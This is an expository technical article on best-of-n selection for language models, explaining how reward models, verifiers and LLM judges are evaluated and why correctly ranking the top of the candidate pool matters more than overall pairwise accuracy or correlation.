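# Why best-of-n selection depends on ranking the top of the pool correctly

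## How best-of-n selection works and how a selector is scored

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without further training. The model answers the same prompt n times, and the answers differ because it chooses its words partly at random. These n answers are called the pool. A separate program, the selector, gives each answer a numerical score, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Some researchers call this method reranking or rejection sampling.

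*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the procedure formally. A language model turns a prompt x into a probability distribution over possible answers. The system draws y₁ to yₙ independently from that distribution, computes a score r(x, yᵢ) for each, and returns the answer with the highest score. This leaves the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common alternative, changes the weights by training the model to produce higher-scoring answers. Best-of-n needs no such training, so a developer can add it to almost any model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. However, generating n answers for every prompt takes about n times the computation of generating one.

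Anthropic described a system of this kind when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the notes to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the model solved 77.2% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified without extra parallel attempts, averaged over ten trials. For its "high compute" figure of 82.0%, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each problem, discarded every patch (a proposed change to the code) that broke tests already visible in the repository, and had an internal scoring model pick the best of the rest. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the filtering step, so it is hard to tell how much of the 4.8-point gain came from the scoring model.

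### Where the scores come from

Selectors come in several kinds, and the names overlap a good deal in practice.

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made theirs from GPT-3 models by adding an output that produces a single value. Developers train such a model on pairs of answers to one prompt, where a person or an automatic check has already marked the better answer. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, the usual training formula treats the scores as a prediction of who wins:

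P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance's Seed laboratory trained one for competitive programming. They ran about 160,000 candidate programs against tests, labelled each program correct or incorrect, and trained a model to predict the label. To score a new program, they run the model on it several times and count the positive results. By the end of training, roughly one in nine of the programs that the verifier passed was still wrong. These errors are the harmful ones for selection, because a wrong program that passes can be chosen as the final answer.

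Mathematical proofs need a finer scale than right or wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the verifier writes an analysis of a proof and then grades it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team ran 32 parallel attempts at each problem, had the generating model grade its own proofs, and kept the one with the highest grade. The selected proofs scored well above the average attempt. However, the final verifier assigned those scores, and the team had trained the generator to satisfy a verifier of this kind, so outside graders might have found a smaller gap. The ByteDance and DeepSeek systems also revise their answers between rounds, so they go somewhat beyond plain best-of-n.

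A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 100. A single grade is coarse, and *Poolwise* (2026) refines it in two ways. For open models, *Poolwise* averages the possible rating digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 makes 4.4. For closed models, it averages ten sampled ratings.

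Some selectors compare two answers at a time without giving either a score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the procedure for these: shuffle the pool, compare two answers, compare the winner with the next answer, and repeat until one is left, which takes n − 1 comparisons. If the best answer loses once, it is eliminated.

Scores at the top of a pool can be very close together, whatever the scoring method. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines a language-model verifier's scores on 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with five recorded runs per task. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the highest and second-highest score for a task was 0.049, and in 14 tasks it was under 0.02. With gaps this small, a little noise in the scoring can change which run is selected.

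### Four measures of a selector

Checking a selector requires an independent measure of the answers' true quality. That measure may be correctness, human preference or, in synthetic studies, the rating of a fixed "gold" reward model. Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human raters because human labels are expensive.

Landesberg illustrates the problem with a pool of four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking one at random yields 0.7425 on average. A perfect selector yields 0.90, so the most that selection can add is 0.1575. Four measures describe how much of that a real selector gets:

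- Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the selector puts in the right order. Four answers make six pairs.
- Top-1 accuracy is how often the selector's first choice is the truly best answer in the pool.
- Regret is the true quality of the best answer minus that of the answer chosen.
- Recovery is the selector's gain over a random pick, divided by the gain that a perfect selector would make.

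The table applies them to three selectors, with the order of the answers written from highest score to lowest.

| Selector's order (true qualities) | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 accuracy | Regret | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 50% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.69, 0.68 | 83% | 0% | 0.20 | −27% |
| All four tied, random pick | 50% (a tie counts half) | 25% | 0.16 on average | 0% |

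The selector in the top row gets every comparison among the three weaker answers backwards and still returns the best one. The selector in the middle row makes one mistake in six, but the mistake is between the two best answers, and the result is worse than a random pick would give on average. (Three of the four answers are below 0.7425, so missing the best one always costs something here.)

Top-1 accuracy is also limited, because it treats a near miss and a bad miss alike. If the runner-up were worth 0.89, choosing it would still count as a failure, although the regret would be only 0.01. Where quality is either right or wrong, several answers may tie for first place, and choosing any of them leaves no regret. Recovery handles these cases better because Landesberg averages true quality over all prompts before dividing, so a prompt whose answers are nearly equal in quality hardly affects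 the figure.

In a pool of two, pairwise accuracy and top-1 accuracy are the same, but selectors with similar accuracy can still differ in regret. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models on pairs of recorded attempts at the same task, with each attempt scored by how much progress it made. A random pick had a regret of 0.807. GPT-4o ordered 65.0% of the pairs correctly and had a regret of 0.514, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ordered 64.9% correctly and had a regret of 0.502. Haiku made slightly more mistakes but had slightly lower regret, so its mistakes must have been on pairs that were, on average, closer in progress.

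The term "pairwise accuracy" also covers more than one measure. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs the preferred answer with each rejected one, so the order of the rejected answers doesn't affect the score. It describes best-of-n accuracy as the stricter test because a single error fails the whole prompt. That is true for pairs built this way. If the errors were independent, a selector that won 80% of these comparisons would rank the preferred answer above three rivals about 51% of the time. The claim does not hold when pairwise accuracy counts every pair in the pool, as the top row of the table shows.

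*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends the pairwise approach on principle. If people only ever say which of two answers they prefer, their choices determine an order but perhaps nothing more, and a numerical "true quality" may not exist. This is a fair objection to regret and recovery, which need numerical quality values. But the error rate the paper proposes covers typical answers from the model, and best-of-n is designed to return an untypical one.

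### Agreement across prompts and ranking within one

All four measures compare answers to the same prompt. Many reports on judges instead give the correlation between scores and true quality across all answers to all prompts, which can be high even for a selector that is useless for best-of-n.

Suppose the pool above also included a harder prompt, whose four answers are each worth 0.50 less than their counterparts for the easier prompt: 0.40, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. Suppose also that a judge gives 75 to every answer to the easier prompt and 25 to every answer to the harder one. Over the eight answers, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.94, but the scores only distinguish the easier prompt from the harder one. Within each prompt all the scores tie, so the system picks at random and recovery is zero.

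A reward model's training formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not affect training. A reward model may therefore rank the answers to each prompt well even though its scores are not comparable across prompts. This does no harm in best-of-n, but it matters in the setting *Poolwise* studies, where answers to different prompts compete for selection. Landesberg makes a similar distinction: overall correlation can be a reasonable check for comparing whole models over many prompts, but a poor one for choosing among answers to a single prompt.

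### Goodhart's law and the claim about the top of the pool

Even a selector that ranks well within each prompt is an imperfect stand-in for true quality, and best-of-n optimizes strongly for its score. This makes it subject to Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Two forms of the law from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification, which Gao and colleagues adopt, apply to best-of-n. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, the link between score and quality that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones.

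A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that it may also make it easier to find an answer that scores well only because of the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues measured how the damage from such errors grows with pool size, using pools of up to 60,000 answers.

Best-of-n returns only the answer the selector scores highest, so the result should depend on how good that answer really is and hardly at all on how the selector orders the weak answers. This should hold more strongly as the pool grows. The calibration curve gives average true quality at each position in the ranking by score, and only its far upper end should matter when n is large.

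If the claim is right, choosing a selector by its benchmark score is unreliable, because the benchmark may count many comparisons that never affect which answer is selected. In the pool of four, the selector with 83% pairwise accuracy picks a worse answer than the one with 50%.

Some benchmarks have come closer to testing best-of-n selection. In most of RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They report that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with results in best-of-n sampling. Its pools are still somewhat artificial. A best-of-n pool holds repeated attempts by one model at the same prompt, but the answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 different models and some human writers, and for certain subjects the builders instructed a model to include subtle errors or go off topic.

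There is also evidence that ordinary pairwise accuracy works well. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares three methods of training a strong reward model on a weaker one's labels. The methods ranked in the same order on pairwise accuracy as on top-1 accuracy in pools of four, where the best method led the other two by about two points on average. But this agreement may not hold in larger pools, because half of all possible pairs in a pool of four include the best answer, compared with only 2% in a pool of 100.

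## Why errors among weak answers rarely change the choice: a pool of eight

A pool of eight answers makes 28 pairs, and only seven of them include the best answer. Suppose the answers' true qualities are 0.90, 0.86, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.08. Picking one at random yields 0.50 on average, and a perfect selector yields 0.90. The table shows three selectors that make mistakes in different places, again listing the answers from highest score to lowest.

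| Selector | Order of the answers (true qualities) | Wrong pairs | Pairwise accuracy | Regret | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.86, 0.70, 0.60, 0.08, 0.16, 0.30, 0.40 | 6 | 78.6% | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0.16, 0.90, 0.86, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.08 | 6 | 78.6% | 0.74 | −85% |
| C | 0.86, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.16, 0.08 | 1 | 96.4% | 0.04 | 90% |

Selector A puts the four worst answers in reverse order. That makes six wrong pairs, but the choice doesn't change because the system would not have returned any of those four answers anyway. Selector B also gets six pairs wrong, because it ranks the seventh-best answer above the six better ones. The system then returns an answer worth 0.16, much worse than a random pick gives on average.

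Selector C swaps the top two answers and ranks the rest correctly. It has the highest pairwise accuracy of the three selectors, but its top-1 accuracy on this pool is zero. The swap lowers the true quality of its top-scored answer by only 0.04, the gap between the two best answers. A and B have the same pairwise accuracy, and B and C have the same top-1 accuracy, but the true quality of the top-scored answer differs for all three.

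The mismatch with pairwise accuracy can be far larger than this. A selector that ranks the best answer first and reverses the other seven gets only 7 of the 28 pairs right, or 25%, and has no regret. A selector that ranks the worst answer first and orders the rest perfectly gets 21 pairs right, or 75%, and returns an answer worth 0.08. In a pool of n answers the two figures are 2/n and 1 − 2/n, so with 100 answers they are 2% and 98%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same count in a proof that, in reinforcement learning, a reward model that is right only about pairs including one good answer can still train a model quickly.

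### Smaller draws from the same eight answers

Selector A's mistakes are harmless when the system scores all eight answers, but they do harm if it draws only some of the eight at random and returns the highest-scored of those. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to work out the results for many pool sizes from one large recorded pool. There are 70 ways to draw four answers from eight. The highest-scored answer is returned in 35 of them, the second in 20, the third in 10, the fourth in 4 and the fifth in 1. The three lowest-scored answers are never returned, because any draw of four includes an answer with a higher score.

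Weighting the true qualities by these chances gives the average quality of the answer returned:

| Selector | Two drawn | Four drawn | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.690 | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| A (four worst reversed) | 0.651 | 0.831 | 0.900 |
| B (seventh-best first) | 0.590 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
| C (top two swapped) | 0.689 | 0.827 | 0.860 |

As more answers are drawn, selector A's loss against a perfect selector shrinks from 0.039 to 0.005 and then to zero. With four drawn, its mistakes matter only when the draw is exactly the four worst answers, which happens in one of every 70 draws. Selector B gets worse as the draw grows, because a larger draw is more likely to include the answer it overrates. Selector C does better than A with two answers drawn and slightly worse with four, although its pairwise accuracy is much higher than A's.

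### The general formula

In ordinary use, the system draws each answer afresh from the model rather than from a fixed list of eight. The same reasoning then gives a general formula in terms of the score quantile u, an answer's position in the distribution of scores for its prompt. An answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the answers the model would give to that prompt. By definition, a fresh answer's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

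An answer at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 answers all fall below it. Each of them does so with probability u, so all of them do with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n answers could be the winner, so the total weight on quantile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true quality at that quantile, and adding up over all quantiles gives the expected true quality of the chosen answer, V(n):

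V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Gui and colleagues prove this and credit the underlying formula to a 2025 paper by Khalaf and colleagues. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal. When scores tie, as they often do with judges that give whole-number grades, Gui and colleagues average the true quality of the tied answers. The formula also holds for an average over many prompts if Q is the average of the prompts' curves.

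The scores themselves don't appear in the formula, only their order. Doubling every score, or taking logarithms of positive scores, would leave V(n) unchanged.

The pool size affects the result only through the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, which moves toward the top very quickly as n grows:

| Part of the score distribution | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 25% | 6.25% | 0.0015% | practically 0 |
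| Top 10% | 19% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Top 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% | 47% |

The winner comes from the lower half only if every answer in the pool does, which has a probability of 1/16 with four answers and about 0.000015 with sixteen. So if two selectors' calibration curves differed by 0.5 throughout the lower half and were identical above it, their results would differ by about 0.03 with four answers and by less than 0.00001 with sixteen.

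With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time (Gui and colleagues round this to half). If a flaw in the selector lowered Q by 0.5 across that top 1%, best-of-64 would lose about 0.24 in average quality. Pairwise accuracy would hardly change if the flaw worked by lifting weak answers into the top 1%, because it would affect only pairs that include one of those answers, which are at most 2% of all pairs.

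The "lower half" means the answers that the selector scores low, which may not be the poor ones. The average of Q over all quantiles is always the model's average quality, whichever selector ranks the answers, so giving low scores to good answers makes the upper part of the curve lower than it could have been. Mistakes are harmless when they only rearrange answers within the lower part of the curve.

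### The value of one more answer

The formula also gives the gain from drawing one more answer. If a system already has n answers, a new one changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The gain is then the difference in average quality between the two answers' quantiles.

Pick any quantile u. The current winner lies below it with probability uⁿ, since all n answers must, and the new answer lies above it with probability 1 − u. The chance that the result jumps past u is therefore uⁿ(1 − u). Each jump gains whatever rise the calibration curve makes along the way, so the expected gain is

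V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the rise in the curve at u. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is small for low u, because the current winner is almost certainly above it already, and small again as u approaches 1, because a new answer rarely lands that high. It peaks at n/(n+1), which is close to 1 − 1/n. For the fifth answer the peak is at the 80th percentile, and for the 65th it is at about the 98.5th. Whether another sample is worth drawing thus depends on the slope of the curve in a narrow band near the top, and the band moves up as the pool grows.

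For the simplest rising curve, Q(u) = u, the formula gives V(n) = n/(n+1). The best answer's average quality is 0.5 in a pool of one and 0.8 in a pool of four. The fifth answer adds 0.033 and the 65th adds only 0.0002.

If the curve rises all the way to the top, every extra answer helps at least slightly, because the weight is never negative. Extra answers can do harm only if the curve falls somewhere, as it does where bad answers crowd the highest scores. Suppose the curve follows Q(u) = u up to the 98th percentile and then drops to 0.3 for the top 2%. A random pick averages 0.486, best-of-4 averages 0.746, and best-of-8 averages 0.786, the highest for any pool size. The average then falls to 0.75 with 16 answers and 0.48 with 64, slightly worse than a random pick.

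A small test pool can miss a flaw of this kind if the flaw is narrow enough. Gui and colleagues prove that if two curves differ only in the top share δ of scores, their results for n answers differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible quality. For a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores, this limit is 0.4% of the range with four answers and 63% with a thousand. Good results at n = 4 are therefore weak evidence of good results at n = 1,000.

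### False positives and false negatives

Overrating a bad answer can do much more harm than overlooking a good one, even when both mistakes put the same number of pairs in the wrong order. In the pool of eight, a selector that ranks the best answer last and orders the others correctly gets seven pairs wrong, but the system still returns the runner-up, which is only 0.04 worse than the best. Ranking the worst answer first and ordering the others correctly also gets seven pairs wrong, but the system then returns an answer 0.82 worse than the best.

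This asymmetry is easiest to calculate when answers are simply right or wrong and the selector simply accepts or rejects them. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct. The false-positive rate a is the share of wrong answers that the selector accepts, and the false-negative rate b is the share of correct answers that it rejects. As *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) sets out, the accepted answers then consist of a correct part, p(1 − b), and a wrong part, (1 − p)a. The precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, is

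precision = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Accepted answers all tie for the highest score, so the system picks among them at random. Once the pool is large enough to almost always contain an accepted answer, the accuracy of best-of-n is about equal to the precision, and more samples cannot raise it further.

Suppose 30% of the model's answers are correct, and the selector accepts 5% of the wrong ones and rejects 30% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the selector accepts 210 of the 300 correct ones and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so its precision is 210/245, or 0.857.

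Now suppose a developer can halve one of the two error rates. Halving the false negative rate, from 30% to 15%, raises precision to 0.879, while halving the false positive rate, from 5% to 2.5%, raises it to 0.923. The odds that an accepted answer is correct start at 210 to 35, or 6 to 1. Halving the false positives doubles the odds to 12 to 1, but halving the false negatives only adds some correct answers to the accepted group, which raises the odds to about 7.3 to 1. Halving the false negatives would raise precision more only if the selector rejected over two-thirds of the correct answers.

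Halving the selector's false negatives raises AUROC, a standard ranking measure, more than halving its false positives does, even though it leads to a lower ceiling. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports AUROC alongside best-of-n accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is in effect pairwise accuracy on such pairs. For a selector that only accepts or rejects, with ties counting half, it equals 1 − (a + b)/2, so the two error rates count equally. The selector above has an AUROC of 0.825. Halving the false negatives raises that to 0.900, while halving the false positives raises it only to 0.8375.

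With small pools, however, that could be the right choice. Sometimes the selector rejects every answer in the pool, and the system then has to pick among rejected answers, most of which are wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, give an exact formula that includes these cases. For the example above, it produces these chances that the chosen answer is correct:

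| Selector | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | Ceiling for large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (a = 0.05, b = 0.30) | 0.617 | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| Half the false negatives | 0.672 | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.879 |
| Half the false positives | 0.636 | 0.821 | 0.910 | 0.923 |

With four answers, the original selector rejects the whole pool about a third of the time, so accepting more correct answers helps more than rejecting more wrong ones. The two improvements are almost equal at eight answers. In this example, lowering the false-positive rate starts to help more at about nine answers, and by sixteen it is clearly better.

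Agrawal and colleagues state this asymmetry more strongly, saying that false positives limit the accuracy best-of-n can reach, while false negatives only slow its approach to that limit. They prove the second part for a selector with no false positives. Every answer it accepts is correct, so a large enough pool makes up for any number of wrongly rejected answers. When there are some false positives, false negatives also lower the limit, though usually by less, as the table shows. *T1* (2025), a paper on verifiers that use outside tools, proves a narrower result that holds for any pool of two or more. If a model is right half the time and the verifier is right more than half the time on both correct and wrong answers, then rejecting wrong answers more reliably raises best-of-n accuracy.

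The ceiling also depends heavily on how often the model is right. When only 1% of 1,000 answers are correct, the same selector accepts 7 of the 10 correct ones and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so its precision falls to about 0.12. A pool of 64 answers contains at least one correct answer 47% of the time, but this selector returns a correct one only about 12% of the time. That is far better than the 1% a random pick would get. Still, even a selector that accepts only one wrong answer in twenty leaves most of the possible gain unused on a hard problem.

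The error rates that Agrawal and colleagues report for existing selectors are much higher than 5%. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of the final answer. On PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps, the model Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. Its precision was still 89%, though these figures imply that about 86% of the steps were correct to begin with. If only 30% had been correct, the same error rates would give a precision of 37%.

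The PRISM training method trains the reward model to score a correct step above a wrong one in the same position. It cut the false-positive rate to 47% and raised the false-negative rate from 4% to 13%, with reported gains in best-of-n accuracy of up to 33%. These results fit the argument that false positives matter more than false negatives, but they don't test it directly. The system in those experiments added up the scores of all the solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total, so a single overrated solution had less influence than it has in plain best-of-n.

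### Why a perfect ranking is enough but not needed

Razin and colleagues prove in a few lines that a selector that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. In any pool, such a selector gives its highest score to the answer with the highest true quality. (Their definition of accuracy requires equal scores for equally good answers, so a tie at the top does no harm.) No selector can return anything better than the best answer in the pool, so none can beat this one on any pool the model might produce, and therefore none can beat it on the average over all pools.

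The result does not carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the score differences as well as their order. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all of the language model's likely answers, training gets almost no signal about which ones to favor. Razin and colleagues measure how much the scores vary across these likely answers, which they call reward variance. They prove a lower limit on the time needed to reach a given improvement. This limit grows as the variance shrinks, rising about tenfold when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000.

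They also tested this by taking a high-quality reward model as the gold model and making a copy that kept the order of all answers but squeezed the scores closer together. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with this copy and compared the result with training on five ordinary reward models. Those five ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. The squeezed copy ordered every pair correctly, yet true quality rose more slowly with it than with the ordinary models.

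That advantage may not last, because with longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality levels off sooner and can fall. Squeezing the scores would not have changed which answer best-of-n picks, because it leaves their order unchanged.

A perfect ranking guarantees the best choice, but selector A shows that it isn't necessary for a given pool. The top-scored answer only has to be the best one, or equal to it, and the order of the others has no effect. Across all the pools a model might produce, an error between two weak answers does occasionally matter, because some pools contain nothing better than those two. For answers in the lower half of the model's answers, this happens in at most one in 2ⁿ pools. A selector can therefore come extremely close to the best possible result while misordering a large share of pairs, provided that those pairs are among the weak answers.

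### Where errors about weak answers still matter

At n = 2, pairwise accuracy and top-1 accuracy are the same, so misranking any pair leads to the wrong choice whenever that pair is drawn. Selectors A and B both choose the better answer in 22 of the 28 possible draws of two, and A does better on average (0.651 against 0.590) only because the answers it misranks are closer in quality. Even in larger pools, errors among mediocre answers matter if the model rarely produces good ones, because the mediocre answers are then often the best available.

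Selector B's mistake is harmful because it ranks a weak answer above the strong ones. All six of its wrong pairs involve a weak answer, so a count of such errors would group it with selector A. An error is harmless only if both answers stay below the one the system returns.

The three selectors' errors are also concentrated by design. If a selector's errors were spread evenly over all pairs, pairwise accuracy would be a better guide to the result. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, work out what pairwise accuracy would imply in that case. In the systems they study, a language model repeatedly proposes changes to machine-learning code, and a judge chooses which change to test with a training run. The judge compares each pair of proposals twice, once in each order, and votes only if both verdicts agree. On recorded pairs with one helpful and one unhelpful change, it voted 82.4% of the time,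 and 79.5% of its votes were right.

Ji and Ding then simulated pools of five proposals, assuming that each comparison goes right or wrong independently of the others, and selected the proposal with the most votes:

| Share of proposals that help | Random pick | Judge's pick | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 54.3% | 43% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 79.7% | 66% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 79% |
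| 80% | 80.0% | 97.3% | 87% |

Even when errors are evenly spread, the same accuracy can give anywhere from a 54% to a 97% chance of picking a helpful proposal, depending on what is in the pool. When only one proposal in five helps, it has to beat four unhelpful ones, and an error in any of those comparisons can put an unhelpful proposal on top.

Conditions in these systems also change as they run. In the public logs that Ji and Ding used, 70% of the proposed changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43% helped from the sixth round on. The judge's accuracy fell from 82.8% at the start to 56.9% after three or more successful changes, while the share of pairs it voted on rose from 76% to 85%.

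## Overall agreement and the choice of the best answer in pools of four to sixteen

Ji and Ding simulated their pools of five. Landesberg tested a judge's choices among real answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Each prompt had four comparable answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrote two under the same instructions and a third under different instructions, and the larger Llama-405B wrote the fourth. Each answer also had a reference score between 0 and 1, which stood in for its true quality. The judge, GPT-5, graded every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest grade won, with ties broken at random.

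| Measure | GPT-5 | Random pick |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference scores, all answers | 0.47 | 0 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order, leaving out ties | 67.6% | 50% |
| Pairs in the right order, ties counting half | 55.2% | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 25% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 0% |

According to Landesberg, teams often take an overall correlation of about 0.5 to mean that a judge is safe to optimize against. GPT-5 came close to that level here, yet it picked the best answer less than a third of the time and captured only about a fifth of the possible gain (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). With 5,000 prompts, chance can't explain a shortfall this large.

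### Where the overall correlation comes from

A judge that only distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones can still agree with the reference scores overall, as in the two-prompt example in the first section. To measure this effect, Landesberg splits every score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts make up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades. Selection depends only on the rest, which comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

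The two parts add up to the overall correlation:

overall correlation = B × √(0.74 × 0.81) + W × √(0.26 × 0.19)

B is the correlation between the prompt averages, and W is the correlation within prompts. With W at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06, and the prompt averages contribute the other 0.41. The overall correlation would still have been 0.41 if GPT-5's grades had been unrelated to quality within each prompt, and only 0.63 if the correlation within prompts had been perfect.

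Landesberg also sketches a proof that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%. This holds because the two parts can vary in size while their sum stays the same.

### Ties for the highest grade

GPT-5 gave the same grade to both answers in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16.1%. It used only about 20 different grades on the 100-point scale. When two answers to the same prompt differed by 0.10 in reference score, GPT-5 graded the better one only about two points higher on average.

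For 99% of prompts, GPT-5 tied at least two answers for the highest grade. The system then picked among them at random, so nearly all of the 21% recovery must have come from excluding answers with lower grades.

The simulation in Landesberg's paper suggests that the number of grades is not the main cause of the loss, although Landesberg attributes much of it to the coarse scale. With the noise in the judge's opinion held fixed, recovery was 57.6% on a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. A 20-level scale therefore lowers recovery by less than three points if the judge uses all of it. GPT-5 probably used only a few of its 20 grades within any one prompt, since most of the variation in its grades was between prompts.

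Breaking ties doesn't help much if the judge can barely tell the tied answers apart. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 grade each answer five times and averaged the grades. This cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Both accuracies are well above the 31.6% for the full set, so they are probably not comparable with it. On a separate set of 300 prompts, asking the judge to reason step by step before grading lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%.

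### Adding one obviously bad answer

The data also include a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Landesberg left it out of the main results, then added it back to see how the measures would change.

| Measure | Four similar answers | With the bad answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Pairs in the right order, leaving out ties | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

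GPT-5 correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included a bad answer, but its accuracy on the harder pairs, where the answers were similar, stayed at 67.6%.

The pool of four from the first section, worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, shows why recovery rises. If a judge gives all four the same grade, its picks average 0.7425 and its recovery is zero. If the pool also contains an answer worth 0.10 that the judge grades lower than the rest, the judge's picks still average 0.7425, but random picks from the five answers average only 0.614. Recovery becomes (0.7425 − 0.614) / (0.90 − 0.614), or 45%, although the judge still picks from the same four answers.

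Regret is 0.1575 in both cases, because neither the best answer nor the judge's choice has changed. Recovery is therefore comparable only between tests whose pools contain similar answers. A developer whose system samples one model repeatedly will rarely see an answer as bad as the fifth one. Landesberg recommends testing on close alternatives like those the system will face.

### Five judges on the same prompts

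Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

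The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It also ranks the five judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer could therefore have used the overall correlation, the ordinary check, to choose between these judges. But they would have overestimated how much a judge could add, because 0.59 looks respectable for a judge that leaves half of the possible gain unused.

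Ties explain some of the differences. With ties excluded, Claude Sonnet 4 ordered 77.7% of pairs correctly and GPT-5.2 ordered 76.5%, but GPT-5.2's recovery was over 20 points higher. GPT-5.2 gave a verdict on three-quarters of the pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 on only two-fifths. Excluding the pairs on which a judge gave no verdict can therefore make its pairwise accuracy look much better than it is.

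Recovery is within about six points of the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. Landesberg gives a simple model in which the two are equal. Suppose quality and score both follow normal distributions (bell curves), with correlation ρ and no ties. An answer whose score is s standard deviations above the mean then has an expected quality ρ × s standard deviations above the mean. If the highest of n scores is on average m standard deviations above the mean, the winner's expected gain in quality is ρ × m. The best of n true qualities is also on average m above the mean, so a perfect selector gains m, and recovery is ρ × m divided by m, or ρ.

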